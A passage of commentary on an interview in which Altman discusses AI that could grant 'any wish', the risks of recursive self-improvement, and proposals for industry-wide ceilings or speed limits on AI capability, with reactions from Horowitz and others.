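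The interview contains something like a definition of "any wish". Altman said, or reported a colleague as saying (the two translations differ), that most things the laws of physics don't forbid may turn out to be possible. This is far broader than any task a user might ask of a computer. It is also a claim about what can eventually exist. A space elevator, for example, would need a great deal of material and many years of construction after a model had designed it. The condition about a ton of compute also means that the people with the most chips will get the first try at the biggest wishes.

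Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", but said he cared more about people continuing to thrive and to be in control. His confidence that the labs could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high", so he wanted common limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". Sanders reports him as saying that governments will need to set the ceiling on intelligence. In both Chinese translations, he says that society will want a ceiling, which leaves open who would enforce it.

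Altman thought such limits on the pace of research mattered more than a rival proposal to make labs release a model to the public before using it to automate AI research. (One translation credits this proposal to Amodei and the other to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) He agreed with the proposal's aim and was open to better ideas. His preference is notable because he had presented abundance as the answer to AI authoritarianism, and the rival proposal would spread access and stop a lab from racing ahead in secret.

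If labs agree to limit how capable AI may become, the leaders will stop at that limit and others can catch up, which should increase competition and lower prices. If they agree only to limit how fast AI may improve, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely. Someone who wants both safety and many more wishes for many more people should therefore give more weight to limiting capability, and should want any speed limit to be strictest for the leader.

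Altman kept most of the hopes he had expressed in July. He still expected AI to make society much richer, wanted several leading companies, and thought that no single model, company or person should hold too much power. He had also become more critical of the promise that machines will provide for people. In the second ifeng translation, he complains that the AI industry has in effect offered people material abundance in exchange for their freedom and their say over the future, which sounds like an invitation to become a "happy pet". A genie that grants any wish could easily lead to the same trade. The main change is that he no longer thinks cheap access is enough to prevent that trade, and also wants to slow or stop some AI research.

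Horowitz, who also calls himself a natural accelerationist, welcomed the change. He said that since the discovery of fire, people have had time to reduce the harm from each new technology, but this time they may not. He recalled Demis Hassabis telling him that Google DeepMind had stepped back from recursive self-improvement because its existing methods were already producing so much value. If so, people might give up less under a limit than it seems, since they could spend years using the AI they already have.

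Others have reasons to distrust the idea of a ceiling. Sanders notes that many researchers doubt a very fast takeoff is close, because computing power and energy are limited and the real world is complicated. For them, a ceiling would solve a problem that may not arise. People who share Torres's objection might welcome a limit but not want the companies to write it. Altman warned in July against letting a few people take control of the future in the name of safety, which could happen if a handful of labs agreed among themselves on how capable everyone's AI may be. An outside inspectorate of the kind he favoured in October would address that worry better than a private agreement.

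Altman told Horowitz that OpenAI was already discussing the details with other labs, and that he was fairly optimistic about reaching an agreement because so many people shared Horowitz's unease. Horowitz pointed out that no company could stop alone.
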